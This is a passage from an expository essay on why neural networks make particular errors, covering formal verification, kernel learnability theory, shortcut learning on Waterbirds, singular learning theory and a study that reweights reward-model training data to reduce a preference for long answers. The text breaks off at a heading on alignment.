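The largest value of a linear function $w \cdot x + b$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^n$ is $b$ plus the sum of the positive weights, so simple addition gives a bound that holds for every input in the cube. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same set of ReLUs is on, so the work of checking a region depends more on how often that set changes within it than on the number of inputs. This is how verifiers can handle images. It also gives a practical reason to prefer simpler functions, and Burfitt and colleagues describe training methods that penalise needless bends and pieces in the decision boundary. In the worst case, though, verifying a ReLU network is still computationally intractable. Simplicity alone is also little evidence of accuracy, since a model that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is very easy to verify but misses every pedestrian.

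Engineers who can accept a small probability of error can test random points from the region. With a volume-based specification, they don't have to label these points, because every point in the region has the same known label. If the model fails on none of 300,000 random points, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it fails on less than $10^{-5}$ of the region's volume, in any number of dimensions. The inputs it receives in use may still be concentrated in the part where it fails.

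### Properties that nobody can write down

Having to write down the property to be proved seems the more serious obstacle. This is possible for ACAS Xu because its inputs are physical quantities and the old lookup table gives the required advice, but nobody has a formula that defines "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, points out in a set of slides that machine learning is attractive precisely where a sound specification is hard to write.

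The usual substitute is *local robustness*, which requires the model to give the same answer everywhere within a distance $r$ of a labelled example. Anyone can write this volume-based specification, but it depends heavily on $r$. In the threshold example, take the training point at 0.55, labelled 1. With $r=0.02$, the model passes and the check misses the error between 0.50 and 0.52. With $r=0.06$, the region extends down to 0.49, so the model would have to give the wrong answer just below 0.50 to pass. The check exposes the error without adding a false requirement only if $r$ is greater than 0.03 and at most 0.05. Choosing such an $r$ requires knowing roughly where the true boundary is, which the labelled points failed to show.

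The same question arises in Ledinot and colleagues' programme, since attaching a label to a volume means deciding how far the label extends. Researchers can use topology to estimate this from the shape of the data, but the estimate is a guess where the data have a hole.

For some tasks, engineers can get properties from existing programs or simulators. If hand-written programs already do the job, an algorithm can search for ranges of inputs on which they agree and turn each range into a rule about the allowed outputs. However, the programs may disagree on the hard cases, where a rule would be most useful. For images, a simulator can draw scenes with a pedestrian in them, so the right answer is already known, but the specification then covers only pedestrians the simulator can draw.

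Where a correct property exists, verification locates errors better than any method that works from samples. If every input from 0.50 to 0.60 must get the answer 1, a verifier that splits the interval finds that the model is wrong on exactly the inputs from 0.50 up to 0.52. Like a test, it does not reveal the cause. Some repair methods can use this result to change the model until the property provably holds, but to predict the next error, an engineer needs to know why training put the boundary at 0.52.

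## Why some patterns are learned and others missed

The threshold model put its boundary at 0.52 because it places the boundary in the middle of any gap in its data. A learner with a different rule for filling gaps would make different mistakes from the same data, so to predict a neural network's errors, we need to know how it fills gaps. The most precise answers come from studying a simpler method, *kernel regression*.

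A *kernel* $K(x,x')$ is a formula that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression answers a new input with a weighted sum of its similarities to the $n$ training inputs:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\,K(x,x_j)$$

Kernel regression finds weights $a_j$ that reproduce the training answers. An optional penalty, the *ridge*, keeps the weights small but makes the fit less exact. Finding the weights only requires solving linear equations, so theorists can calculate much more about kernel regression than about networks in general.

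### How a very wide network resembles a kernel

Suppose a training step corrects a network's answer on input $x'$. The step changes all the weights $\theta$ a little, which also changes the answer on every other input $x$. For a small step, the change at $x$ is proportional to

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

This is the *neural tangent kernel*. It measures how much correcting one input affects the answer on another.

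In most networks this kernel changes during training. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that it stays almost fixed in a network with extremely wide layers and a common choice of starting weights. Each weight moves very little, but there are so many that the output still changes a lot. If such a network trains in small steps on squared error, it learns the same function as kernel regression with that fixed kernel (reviewed in Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*).

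### Dividing the target into patterns

A kernel and an input distribution determine a set of basic patterns, the *eigenmodes* $\phi_i$. Any target function $g$ is a sum of them, $g(x)=\sum_i v_i\phi_i(x)$, where $v_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in $g$. Each pattern has an *eigenvalue* $\lambda_i$, which measures how strongly the kernel weights it.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, define the *learnability* of each pattern. Averaged over training sets, the fitted function contains this fraction of it:

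$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad \sum_i L_i=n$$

The number $\kappa$ is the same for every pattern, and the second equation determines it when there is no ridge. Each training example adds one unit of learnability, which is split among the patterns. The result for the sum is an exact theorem, while the formula for each $L_i$ relies on an approximation that the researchers checked by experiment.

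As an example, let the inputs be compass bearings, and let the kernel depend only on the angle between two bearings. The patterns are then waves around the circle. Suppose the ten slowest waves, with one to five cycles, have $\lambda=1$, and 90 faster ones, with six to 50 cycles, have $\lambda=0.01$. With 20 examples,

$$\frac{10}{1+\kappa}+\frac{90\times0.01}{0.01+\kappa}=20$$

gives $\kappa\approx0.074$. The slow waves have a learnability of 0.93 and the fast ones 0.12.

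For labels without noise, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\,\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2$$

Each term in the last sum corresponds to one pattern, so the formula divides the error among named parts of the target. The table gives the error when the target is a single wave, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Examples | Learnability, slow wave | Learnability, fast wave | Error, slow wave | Error, fast wave |
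|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.009 | 1.54 |
| 60 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.0002 | 0.53 |

With 20 examples of a fast wave, the model does worse than it would with no training data. At so few points, a fast wave looks like a mixture of slow ones, and the kernel biases the model towards the slow waves.

On this account, we can also change how well a wave is learned by changing its eigenvalue. If we redesign the kernel so that one fast wave has an eigenvalue of 1, that wave's learnability rises from 0.12 to 0.93 with the same 20 examples, and its error falls from 1.54 to 0.01. The learnability of the slow waves drops slightly, from 0.931 to 0.925.

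The average fit also shows where the errors lie. Let the target be $\cos x+0.2\cos10x$, and let the required answer be "yes" wherever the target is positive. The average fit keeps 93% of the slow wave but only 12% of the fast one. The required answer changes from yes to no at 84.1°, but the average fit changes at 88.6°. It is therefore wrong between those angles and in the mirror-image stretch from 271.4° to 275.9°, which together make up 2.5% of the circle.

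A single model is less predictable than the average one. With 20 examples, the formulas give a scatter between training sets of about 0.13 at every bearing, enough to move the crossing by roughly 8°. They don't predict the direction of the deviation for a particular training set.

### Tests on real networks

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived equivalent error formulas and compared them with trained networks. They spread inputs evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, where slowly varying patterns have larger eigenvalues than rapidly varying ones. The formulas closely predicted the errors of a two-layer network 10,000 neurons wide and a four-layer network only 500 neurons wide. The four-layer network began to learn patterns of degree 2 after about 200 examples and did not learn patterns of degree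 4 in the range tested. The formulas also fitted the average error on 8,000 handwritten digits.

This tendency to favour slowly varying patterns is known as *spectral bias*. A model with this bias can need a very large number of examples. In $d$ dimensions there are about $d^k/k!$ patterns of degree $k$, and the model needs roughly that many examples to learn them. For inputs with 3,072 numbers, the size of a small colour photograph, this is about 4.7 million examples for degree 2 and 4.8 billion for degree 3. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so these figures do not apply to them directly.

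Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested networks 500 neurons wide on artificial tasks and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the theory's predictions again matched the results well. In one test, the theory still worked for networks as narrow as 20 neurons.

They also identified a rule that these networks can hardly learn. The *parity* of a string of bits says whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. For odd $d$, any kernel that treats all directions alike, such as that of a fully connected network, needs at least

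$$2^{d-1}\left(1-\sqrt{\epsilon}\right)$$

examples to bring the squared error on $d$ bits down to $\epsilon$. Getting it to 0.25, when always answering zero gives 1, takes a quarter of all possible inputs. A programmer can write the rule in one line, but for these models it is the least learnable of all the odd-sized parity patterns.

### When the inputs change

The bound on changed data by Ben-David and colleagues does not reflect where a model's errors lie. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula for kernel regression that does. It uses an *overlap matrix*, which records how the patterns relate to each other on the new inputs:

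$$O_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\phi_i(x)\phi_j(x)]$$

The new error of the average fit is then

$$\sum_{i,j}(1-L_i)(1-L_j)\,v_iv_j\,O_{ij}$$

and the full formula adds the scatter between training sets. If the inputs have not changed, $O_{ij}$ is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, which gives back the ordinary error.

A shift in the inputs can reduce the error as well as increase it. In the compass example, the average fit misses 88% of the fast wave. That wave's contribution to the error doubles if the new bearings all lie at its peaks and troughs, and vanishes if they all lie where it crosses zero.

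Canatar and colleagues checked this on 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They used their formula to search for the mix of test images that would make the error lowest or highest, then measured the error of real networks 2,000 neurons wide, which matched the predictions. They also used the formula to search for the best 30 training images, and it tended to select typical-looking digits near the centre of each class. Images chosen for one training-set size could give worse results when more examples were used.

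Another of their examples is an error that more training data of the same kind does not reduce. If some direction in the inputs never varies in the training data, the model learns nothing about its effect. A pedestrian detector trained only in clear weather would have this problem with fog.

Canatar and colleagues list the theory's limits. An engineer using it to choose training data must know the test distribution exactly. The calculation requires a lot of computation for large datasets, and the derivation is not fully rigorous. Among neural networks, the theory covers only those that behave like a fixed kernel.

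### Networks that learn their own features

Most successful networks change their internal features to suit the task during training, rather than behaving like a fixed kernel throughout. Simon, Kunin and colleagues show the difference by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three, in two runs with the same architecture and data. When they multiply the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly move, although its error falls. When they multiply the output by 0.1 instead, the weights grow and line up with the directions of the three neurons.

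Fixed-kernel theory therefore often overestimates how many examples a network needs. Theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods for some targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) adds that the effective number of dimensions a network uses can shrink during training, which fixed-kernel theory cannot represent. The theory may still suit some later stages of training, since recent evidence suggests that fine-tuning changes a language model in a nearly linear way.

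Some predictions do carry over. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a simple approximation for the eigenvalues on real images. Let $\gamma_i$ be the variance of the data in direction $i$. A pattern that uses direction $i$ to the power $\alpha_i$ has an eigenvalue of about

$$\lambda_\alpha=c_{|\alpha|}\prod_i\gamma_i^{\alpha_i}$$

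where $c_{|\alpha|}$ depends on the kernel and the pattern's total degree. Suppose $c_1=1$ and $c_2=0.5$, overall brightness has a variance of 0.3, and some fine texture has a variance of 0.001. A curved dependence on brightness gets $0.5\times0.3^2=0.045$, while a straight-line dependence on texture gets only 0.001. The curve should come first, even though a straight line is the simpler shape.

Karkada and colleagues used the variances and a breakdown of the target into such patterns to predict how kernel regression's error falls with more data on ImageNet and two other image collections. They then trained three-layer networks, which unlike kernel regression learn features, each on a single pattern. The networks learned the patterns in the predicted order, with training time roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$. In the brightness example, the texture would take nearly seven times as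 long to learn.

The approximation worked better on complex photographs than on handwritten digits or tables of measurements, whose distributions are further from a bell curve. The evidence for the networks that learn features is about how long they take to learn one pattern at a time, so it doesn't show which inputs a network trained on real labels will get wrong.

### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds photographs

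Eigenvalues explain how a model can miss a pattern that the kernel disfavours. Shortcuts are a further problem, since the training data contain two patterns that each predict most of the labels, but only one is the required rule.

*Waterbirds* is the standard test case. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020) by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of each type appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

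Their standard network classified about 97% of test pictures correctly when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted by their training proportions, but only 60% in the worst combination. Waterbirds on land, like fog in the summer photographs, are too rare to affect the average much. A 40% error rate on them would add only half a percentage point to the average error.

Two common explanations for why a model relies on the background are that it supplies information the bird's shape lacks and that it is simpler to learn. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether models would still learn such shortcuts if the background had neither advantage. They studied tasks in which a simple linear rule based on shape always gives the right answer, while the background is only sometimes right. They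 found two reasons why a model still uses the background in these tasks.

### The geometric skew

Let $s$ be the evidence from a bird's shape and $b$ the background, with positive values for waterbirds and water. A linear classifier scores each picture as $ws+ub$ and labels it a waterbird if the score is positive. The *max-margin* classifier uses the smallest weights that give every waterbird in the training set a score of at least 1 and every other bird a score of at most −1. Gradient descent eventually approaches this classifier if a linear rule can separate the classes.

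If every bird has $s=\pm1$ and every background has $b=\pm1$, the best weights are $w=1$ and $u=0$, and the classifier ignores the background no matter how rare the mismatched birds are. This puzzled Nagarajan and colleagues, because real classifiers given the same four kinds of picture do use the background.

The difference is that real birds vary in how clear their shape is. A large sample probably contains some hard cases, while a small one may contain none. Suppose the hardest matched bird has shape evidence of 0.2 and the hardest mismatched one, from a much smaller group, has 1. (Landbirds are the mirror image.) The weights must satisfy

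$$0.2w+u\ge1,\qquad w-u\ge1$$

Using shape alone requires $w=5$. But $w=5/3$ and $u=2/3$ also satisfy both conditions, and these weights are only a little over a third as large overall, so the max-margin classifier has these weights instead. It uses the background for the hard matched birds and shape for the few mismatched ones. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference between the weights needed for the small group and for the whole dataset a *geometric skew*.

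The classifier gets every mismatched bird with shape evidence below 0.4 wrong, and no others. For example, a waterbird with shape evidence of 0.3 scores 1.17 on water and −0.17 on land, so the classifier gets it right only on water. Adding one mismatched bird with shape evidence of 0.2 to the training set removes the skew, because the weights then have to be $w=5$ and $u=0$, whereas adding a thousand with shape evidence of 1 leaves the weights unchanged.

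The general theorem uses the ratio $r$ between the size of the shape weights needed for the mismatched group alone and for all the data. If the background is always 1 or −1, then

$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\;u\;\le\;\frac1r-1$$

Here $r=1/5$, so $u$ must lie between 0.11 and 4, and its actual value is 0.67. As mismatched examples become rarer, $r$ tends to fall and the lower limit rises towards 1. Nagarajan and colleagues observed on image data that larger samples need larger weights. They suspect that hard examples are the reason, but did not prove it.

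They also tested deep networks by adding a coloured line to CIFAR-10 photographs. The line's colour predicted the class only during training, and accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points when the link disappeared. They argue that the same geometry causes this drop, since the network needs larger weights to fit more of the dataset.

### The statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, a model can rely on the background because training stops before it reaches the max-margin solution. In the earlier example of four kinds of picture, with $s=\pm1$ and $b=\pm1$, a share $p=0.95$ might have matching backgrounds. At the start of training, every example contributes equally to the gradient, so the update to the shape weight is proportional to 1 and the update to the background weight is proportional to $0.95-0.05=0.9$.

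The mismatched birds then pull the background weight back until the two sides balance. With an exponential loss, it settles at

$$u=\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\approx1.47$$

The shape weight keeps growing, but only as the logarithm of the training time, because each example changes the weights less as the model becomes more confident. Reducing $u/w$ from 0.2 to 0.1 takes about 1,600 times as long. Nagarajan and colleagues prove more generally that the model's reliance on the shortcut shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, and that it shrinks more slowly for larger $p$.

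This *statistical skew* does not by itself cause errors on these four kinds of picture, because the shape weight stays larger than the background weight. Errors appear if a bird's shape is less clear, or the background more vivid, than in training.

To isolate the effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of each image, one with a matching shortcut and one with a mismatched one. They then repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the mismatched copies ten to one. Repeating an image adds no harder cases, so it leaves the geometry unchanged. Networks trained on the repeated data still relied more on the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10. Since only the proportions changed, this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the greater reliance.

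### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gave the name *gradient starvation* to a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. This is 0.5 at the start. Once the background alone gives a matched bird a score of 4, it has fallen to

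$$\frac{1}{1+e^4}\approx0.018$$

That example now teaches the model very little about shape. A mismatched bird, whose background favours the wrong class, still contributes a training signal of 0.982. If 5% of the birds are mismatched, they supply about three-quarters of the remaining training signal for shape. If none are mismatched, almost no signal remains.

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) demonstrates this with a network of 500 neurons and two classes of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly lets a straight line separate the classes, and the network then uses only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several kinds of regularisation, another optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

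More recent theory says when the shortcut wins. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified network that it learns the shortcut faster in early training if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and the required feature, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. At $\alpha=0.95$, the shortcut needs to be only 11% stronger. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a harder required rule, the exclusive-or of two bits, in a two-layer network. A linear shortcut competes with this rule, and inevitably dominates it when the correlation is as strong as possible.

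These results suggest that one fix is to stop the network from using the feature it learns most easily. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) does this by removing the dominant directions from each training step, and reports that the network then finds more complex features in a difficult test case. It adds that no general solution to this bias is known.

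### Predicting which inputs fail

For the compass bearings and the linear bird classifier, these theories predict particular errors and the change that would remove them. For a large trained network, the evidence is mostly about averages. The kernel theory could in principle give an expected error for each photograph, but this requires the patterns of the network's kernel and the correct labels, which are used to break the target down into those patterns. The experiments compare the theory's predictions with the average error over many test inputs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues say that theories of this type are mainly meant to describe "coarse aggregate statistics", and expect the study of networks' internal workings to complement them.

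The theory of skews comes closer, since it predicts which group will fail (birds on the wrong background) and that failures will increase as these birds become rarer in training. It does not predict the 60% accuracy on Waterbirds or which 40% of the group the network will get wrong. The linear example suggests that these should be the birds with the least distinct shapes. One could test this by training a second network on birds against plain backgrounds, using its scores to rank the mismatched birds, and checking whether the first network's errors come from the bottom of the ranking. The accuracy figures that Nagarajan and colleagues report for whole test sets are not detailed enough to test this.

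It also matters whether the network has failed to learn shape or has learned it but given the background more weight. Gradient starvation suggests the first explanation, while the geometric skew allows the second. Retraining only the network's last layer can help distinguish between them.

Engineers can also miss a shortcut because they don't think to look for it. In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most photographs of cats and dogs blue and a minority green, with no correlation between the tint and the animal. But when every test photograph was green, the network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which nobody could have seen by looking at the pictures.

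## Why training can settle on a simpler, wrong rule

A rule that uses only the background gets about 5% of the Waterbirds training pictures wrong. A rule based on the bird's shape could fit the data better. According to *singular learning theory*, training may still settle on the background rule because many more settings of the network's weights may produce it. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory over two decades for Bayesian statistics, and other researchers have since tried to apply it to neural networks.

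### Many settings, one function

The model $f(x)=abx$ has two weights, but the function it computes depends only on their product. For example, $a=2,b=3$ and $a=1,b=6$ both give $f(x)=6x$.

Neural networks contain much more of this redundancy. If a network multiplies a neuron's output by zero, the weights leading into that neuron can take any values without changing the network's output. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the dimension of the set of functions a network can represent as a more precise measure of its flexibility than the number of weights. But this dimension is a single number for the whole network, and comparing two rules the network could learn requires a number for each.

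Watanabe's measure is based on volume. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, and let $K(w)$ be the excess loss at weights $w$, above the lowest the model can reach. Spread a prior probability over all settings of the weights, and let $v(\epsilon)$ be the share with an excess loss of at most $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks,

$$v(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right)^{m-1}$$

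The exponent $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. The whole number $m$ makes a smaller correction, and $c$ is a constant.

In an ordinary bowl-shaped valley, each weight adds one half to $\lambda$, so a model with $d$ weights has $\lambda=d/2$. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) contrasts this with the loss $K=a^2b^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero. This loss has two weights, but its $\lambda$ is $1/2$ rather than 1. The table gives the share of weight settings within $\epsilon$ of the best loss when both weights range from −1 to 1.

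| Allowed excess loss | Bowl, $a^2+b^2$ | Cross, $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

When the requirement is made 100 times stricter, a hundredth of the settings in the bowl still meet it, compared with about a seventh of those in the cross. A rule with a small $\lambda$ is "simple" in the sense that many settings produce it almost exactly.

### The trade-off between loss and volume

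A Bayesian learner does not choose one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability, the *posterior*, which combines the prior with how well the setting fits the data. After $n$ examples with average training loss $\ell_n(w)$, the weight of a region $U$ around a solution $u$ is

$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-n\ell_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior. An excess loss of $\epsilon$ divides a setting's weight by $e^{n\epsilon}$, so settings with an excess much above $1/n$ contribute little. Those that remain have a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$. Multiplying this by $e^{-n\ell_n(u)}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives *Watanabe's free-energy formula*:

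$$-\ln Z_n(U)\approx n\,\ell_n(u)+\lambda\ln n$$

The region with the lower value has more of the posterior probability. The formula leaves out terms that grow more slowly than $\ln n$.

The same coefficient also determines how well a Bayesian learner generalises. If the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the learner's expected excess loss on new inputs is about $\lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. With $\lambda=50$ and $n=10{,}000$, this is 0.005. For a network with $d=1{,}000{,}000$ weights, the ordinary formula $\lambda=d/2$ would give $\lambda=500{,}000$ and an excess loss of 50. Like the bounds on the average error, $\lambda/n$ does not identify which inputs the model gets wrong.

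Suppose rule A has an excess loss of 0.01 and $\lambda=5$, while rule B has no excess loss and $\lambda=50$. Rule A has more posterior weight as long as

$$0.01\,n<45\ln n$$

which holds until $n$ is about 48,600. With 10,000 examples, the Bayesian learner is almost certain of A, even though A fits the data worse. The change is abrupt. Near the crossover, every 1,000 further examples multiply the odds in favour of B by nearly 9,000.

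We can also use the formula to work out which extra examples would help. Suppose A's excess loss comes entirely from 1% of the examples, such as birds on the wrong background, and each adds 1 to A's total loss. At the crossover, the learner has seen about 486 of these counterexamples. If they instead make up 2% of the data and the learning coefficients stay the same, the crossover comes at about 22,600 examples, of which 451 are counterexamples, so the learner needs a similar number in both cases. Adding pictures on which the rules agree would slightly favour A, because it raises $\ln n$ but not the total difference in loss.

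One well-chosen mismatched bird was enough to correct the linear bird classifier of Nagarajan and colleagues, so these theories can imply quite different repairs for the same shortcut. Which theory to follow depends on which idealised learner the real network resembles.

If two rules fit the data equally well, the one with the smaller $\lambda$ eventually has nearly all the posterior weight. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ gives odds of roughly 10,000 to 1. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) hypothesises that the posterior can therefore favour programs that predict "properly" as well as accurately. Levine is more cautious, noting that nothing in the theory makes the favoured solution the intended one rather than a shortcut. This caution seems right, because volume measures how many parameter settings produce a rule, not whether the rule is correct outside the training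 data.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights, so researchers estimate the *local learning coefficient* instead. This coefficient describes the neighbourhood of the solution $w^*$ that training reached. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) distinguishes it from the coefficient of the whole model.

The estimate comes from adding noise. Starting at $w^*$, the program takes many small steps of gradient descent with random noise added to each, while a penalty pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. It then computes

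$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\overline{\ell_n(w)}-\ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

where the bar means the average over the settings visited. A smaller $\beta$ lets the weights wander further, and the usual choice is $1/\ln n$. In a wide, flat valley the loss rises little, so $\hat\lambda$ is small. For a single weight with loss $w^2$, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$ if we ignore the pull back to $w^*$, and the formula gives the correct value of 1/2.

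Nobody knows the correct learning coefficient for large networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the sampling method used to estimate it is not guaranteed to converge and can take a lot of resources to tune. The paper gives an algorithm that always finds the exact value, but only for polynomials in two variables. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains that if the sampling steps are too large, the weights can drop into a different solution with a lower loss, and the estimate no longer describes the original one.

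The method is also less reliable for smaller parts of a network. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) examined a small network in which the estimates converged for the whole network and for separate blocks, but not for single directions in the space of weights.

Researchers also track $\hat\lambda$ during training, and it sometimes jumps as the network forms a new piece of internal structure. This use goes beyond the definition. Levine notes that the local coefficient is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but in at least one well-understood kind of network, the plateaus between jumps lie at *saddles*, where the loss can still fall in some directions.

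### Transformers that abandon a general rule

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, tested the trade-off on *transformers*, the type of network behind most language models. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of an input $x$, made of eight numbers, and an answer

$$y=t\cdot x+\text{noise}$$

For each sequence, the researchers drew $t$, the eight hidden numbers, from a fixed list of $M$ possibilities and kept it the same throughout. The network had to predict each answer from the pairs before it.

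A network can solve this by memorising the list and finding the entry that best fits the pairs so far. It can also use *ridge regression*, a standard method of fitting a line, which works for values of $t$ that are not on the list. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution for any finite $M$, but its advantage over ridge regression shrinks as the list grows.

The free-energy formula suggests that training should go straight to memorising a short list, because doing so is both accurate and simple. For a list of medium length, ridge regression is simpler but less accurate than memorising, so the network should learn ridge regression first and later switch to memorising. For a very long list, the gain from memorising is so small that the network should stay with ridge regression throughout a normal training run.

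Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of 1 to 32,768 entries, and on an unlimited supply of values. The finished networks behaved like the memorising method when the list had up to 128 entries, and like ridge regression when it had 362 or more. With between 16 and 128 entries, the error on values of $t$ outside the list first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose again as training continued.

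They then estimated the learning coefficients of the finished networks. As the explanation requires, the estimate for networks that memorised rose with the length of the list, and it passed the value for ridge regression at around the length where the temporary use of ridge regression began.

Some results fit less well. The estimate stopped rising above 32 entries, possibly because the networks were memorising incompletely. The formula also implies that the networks should eventually stop using ridge regression for any finite list, but above the threshold they never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have had too little training or capacity, or that gradient descent may really differ from Bayesian learning. They predicted the order of events but not the training step at which the change would happen.

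In this experiment the simpler rule, ridge regression, generalises better to new tasks, unlike the background rule for Waterbirds. Whether it counts as wrong depends on the operational domain. It is slightly inaccurate if only values from the list will occur in use. If other values will occur, the memorising network has a large error region that tests on the training distribution cannot detect.

### How a model responds to changes in its data

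To apply the free-energy formula, researchers must already know both rules. *Susceptibilities* start from the trained model instead. In physics, a susceptibility can describe how much a material's magnetisation changes in a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (2025) adapts the idea to neural networks, where a susceptibility measures how the loss associated with one component of the network would respond to a small change in the training data.

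Let $\phi$ be any quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a set of test questions. Let $\langle\phi\rangle$ be its average over the posterior near the trained model, and let $h$ be a small share of the training weight that we move to one example $z$. The susceptibility is

$$\chi_z(\phi)=\frac{1}{n\beta}\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle}{\partial h}=-\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\;\ell_z-L\right]$$

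where $\ell_z$ is the loss on the example and $L$ the average training loss. The second equality means that nobody has to retrain the model to calculate the response. The noisy steps that serve to estimate $\lambda$ also supply the covariance.

Suppose the steps visit two settings equally often, both with the same average training loss. The first has a loss of 0.2 on the example and 0.5 on the test questions, and the second has 0.4 and 0.9. The covariance of the two losses is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Giving the example more weight makes the first setting more probable and lowers the expected test loss. *Bayesian influence functions* use nearly the same calculation.

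*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies this to single tokens in language models and looks for clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. According to Levine, related methods have found tens of thousands of candidate structures in a model with a billion weights, but someone still has to show that the model uses them.

### Correcting a preference for long answers

*Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation by starting with a desired change in the model and solving for the change in data that should produce it. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied this method to a known error in *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers train the chatbot to get high scores. Reward models tend to give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, partly because people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in several public training sets.

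The researchers trained a reward model with nine billion weights on 74,508 pairs of answers. They tested it on RM-Bench, where a model must pick the better of two answers. On Easy questions the better answer is also longer or has more formatting, on Normal questions the two answers match in style, and on Hard questions the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

They estimated how each training pair affected the losses on these three sets. Let $\hat\chi$ be the table of these susceptibilities and $d\mu$ the desired changes in loss. They set the weight of training pair $j$ to

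$$\rho_j=1+\alpha\left(\hat\chi^{\dagger}d\mu\right)_j$$

Here $\dagger$ denotes the *pseudo-inverse*, which gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of that change. The researchers aimed to raise the loss on Easy questions and lower it on the others. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs. They then retrained the model, repeating the experiment with five random seeds.

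| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The new model relied much less on style but did not judge content better, since its accuracy on Normal questions fell slightly. Reweighting pairs by length worked far worse. The weights also helped two other models of the same family, one smaller and one larger, without being recalculated.

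As a side effect of the change, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy RM-Bench questions that touch on safety but should be answered rather than refused. Wang and colleagues suspected training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, because giving less weight to long answers would also weaken the training against refusing. They found 2,112 such pairs, and an experiment that treated these pairs differently confirmed that they caused most of the fall.

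The evidence for the repair is weaker, because the researchers used RM-Bench both to set the repair's target and to compute the main score. They also consulted their second benchmark when choosing the settings, and accuracy on it fell by 1.4 points. The result does not depend on whether the preference for style has a smaller $\lambda$ than judging content, so it supports using susceptibilities but not the free-energy account of why the preference arose.

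### The argument from alignment

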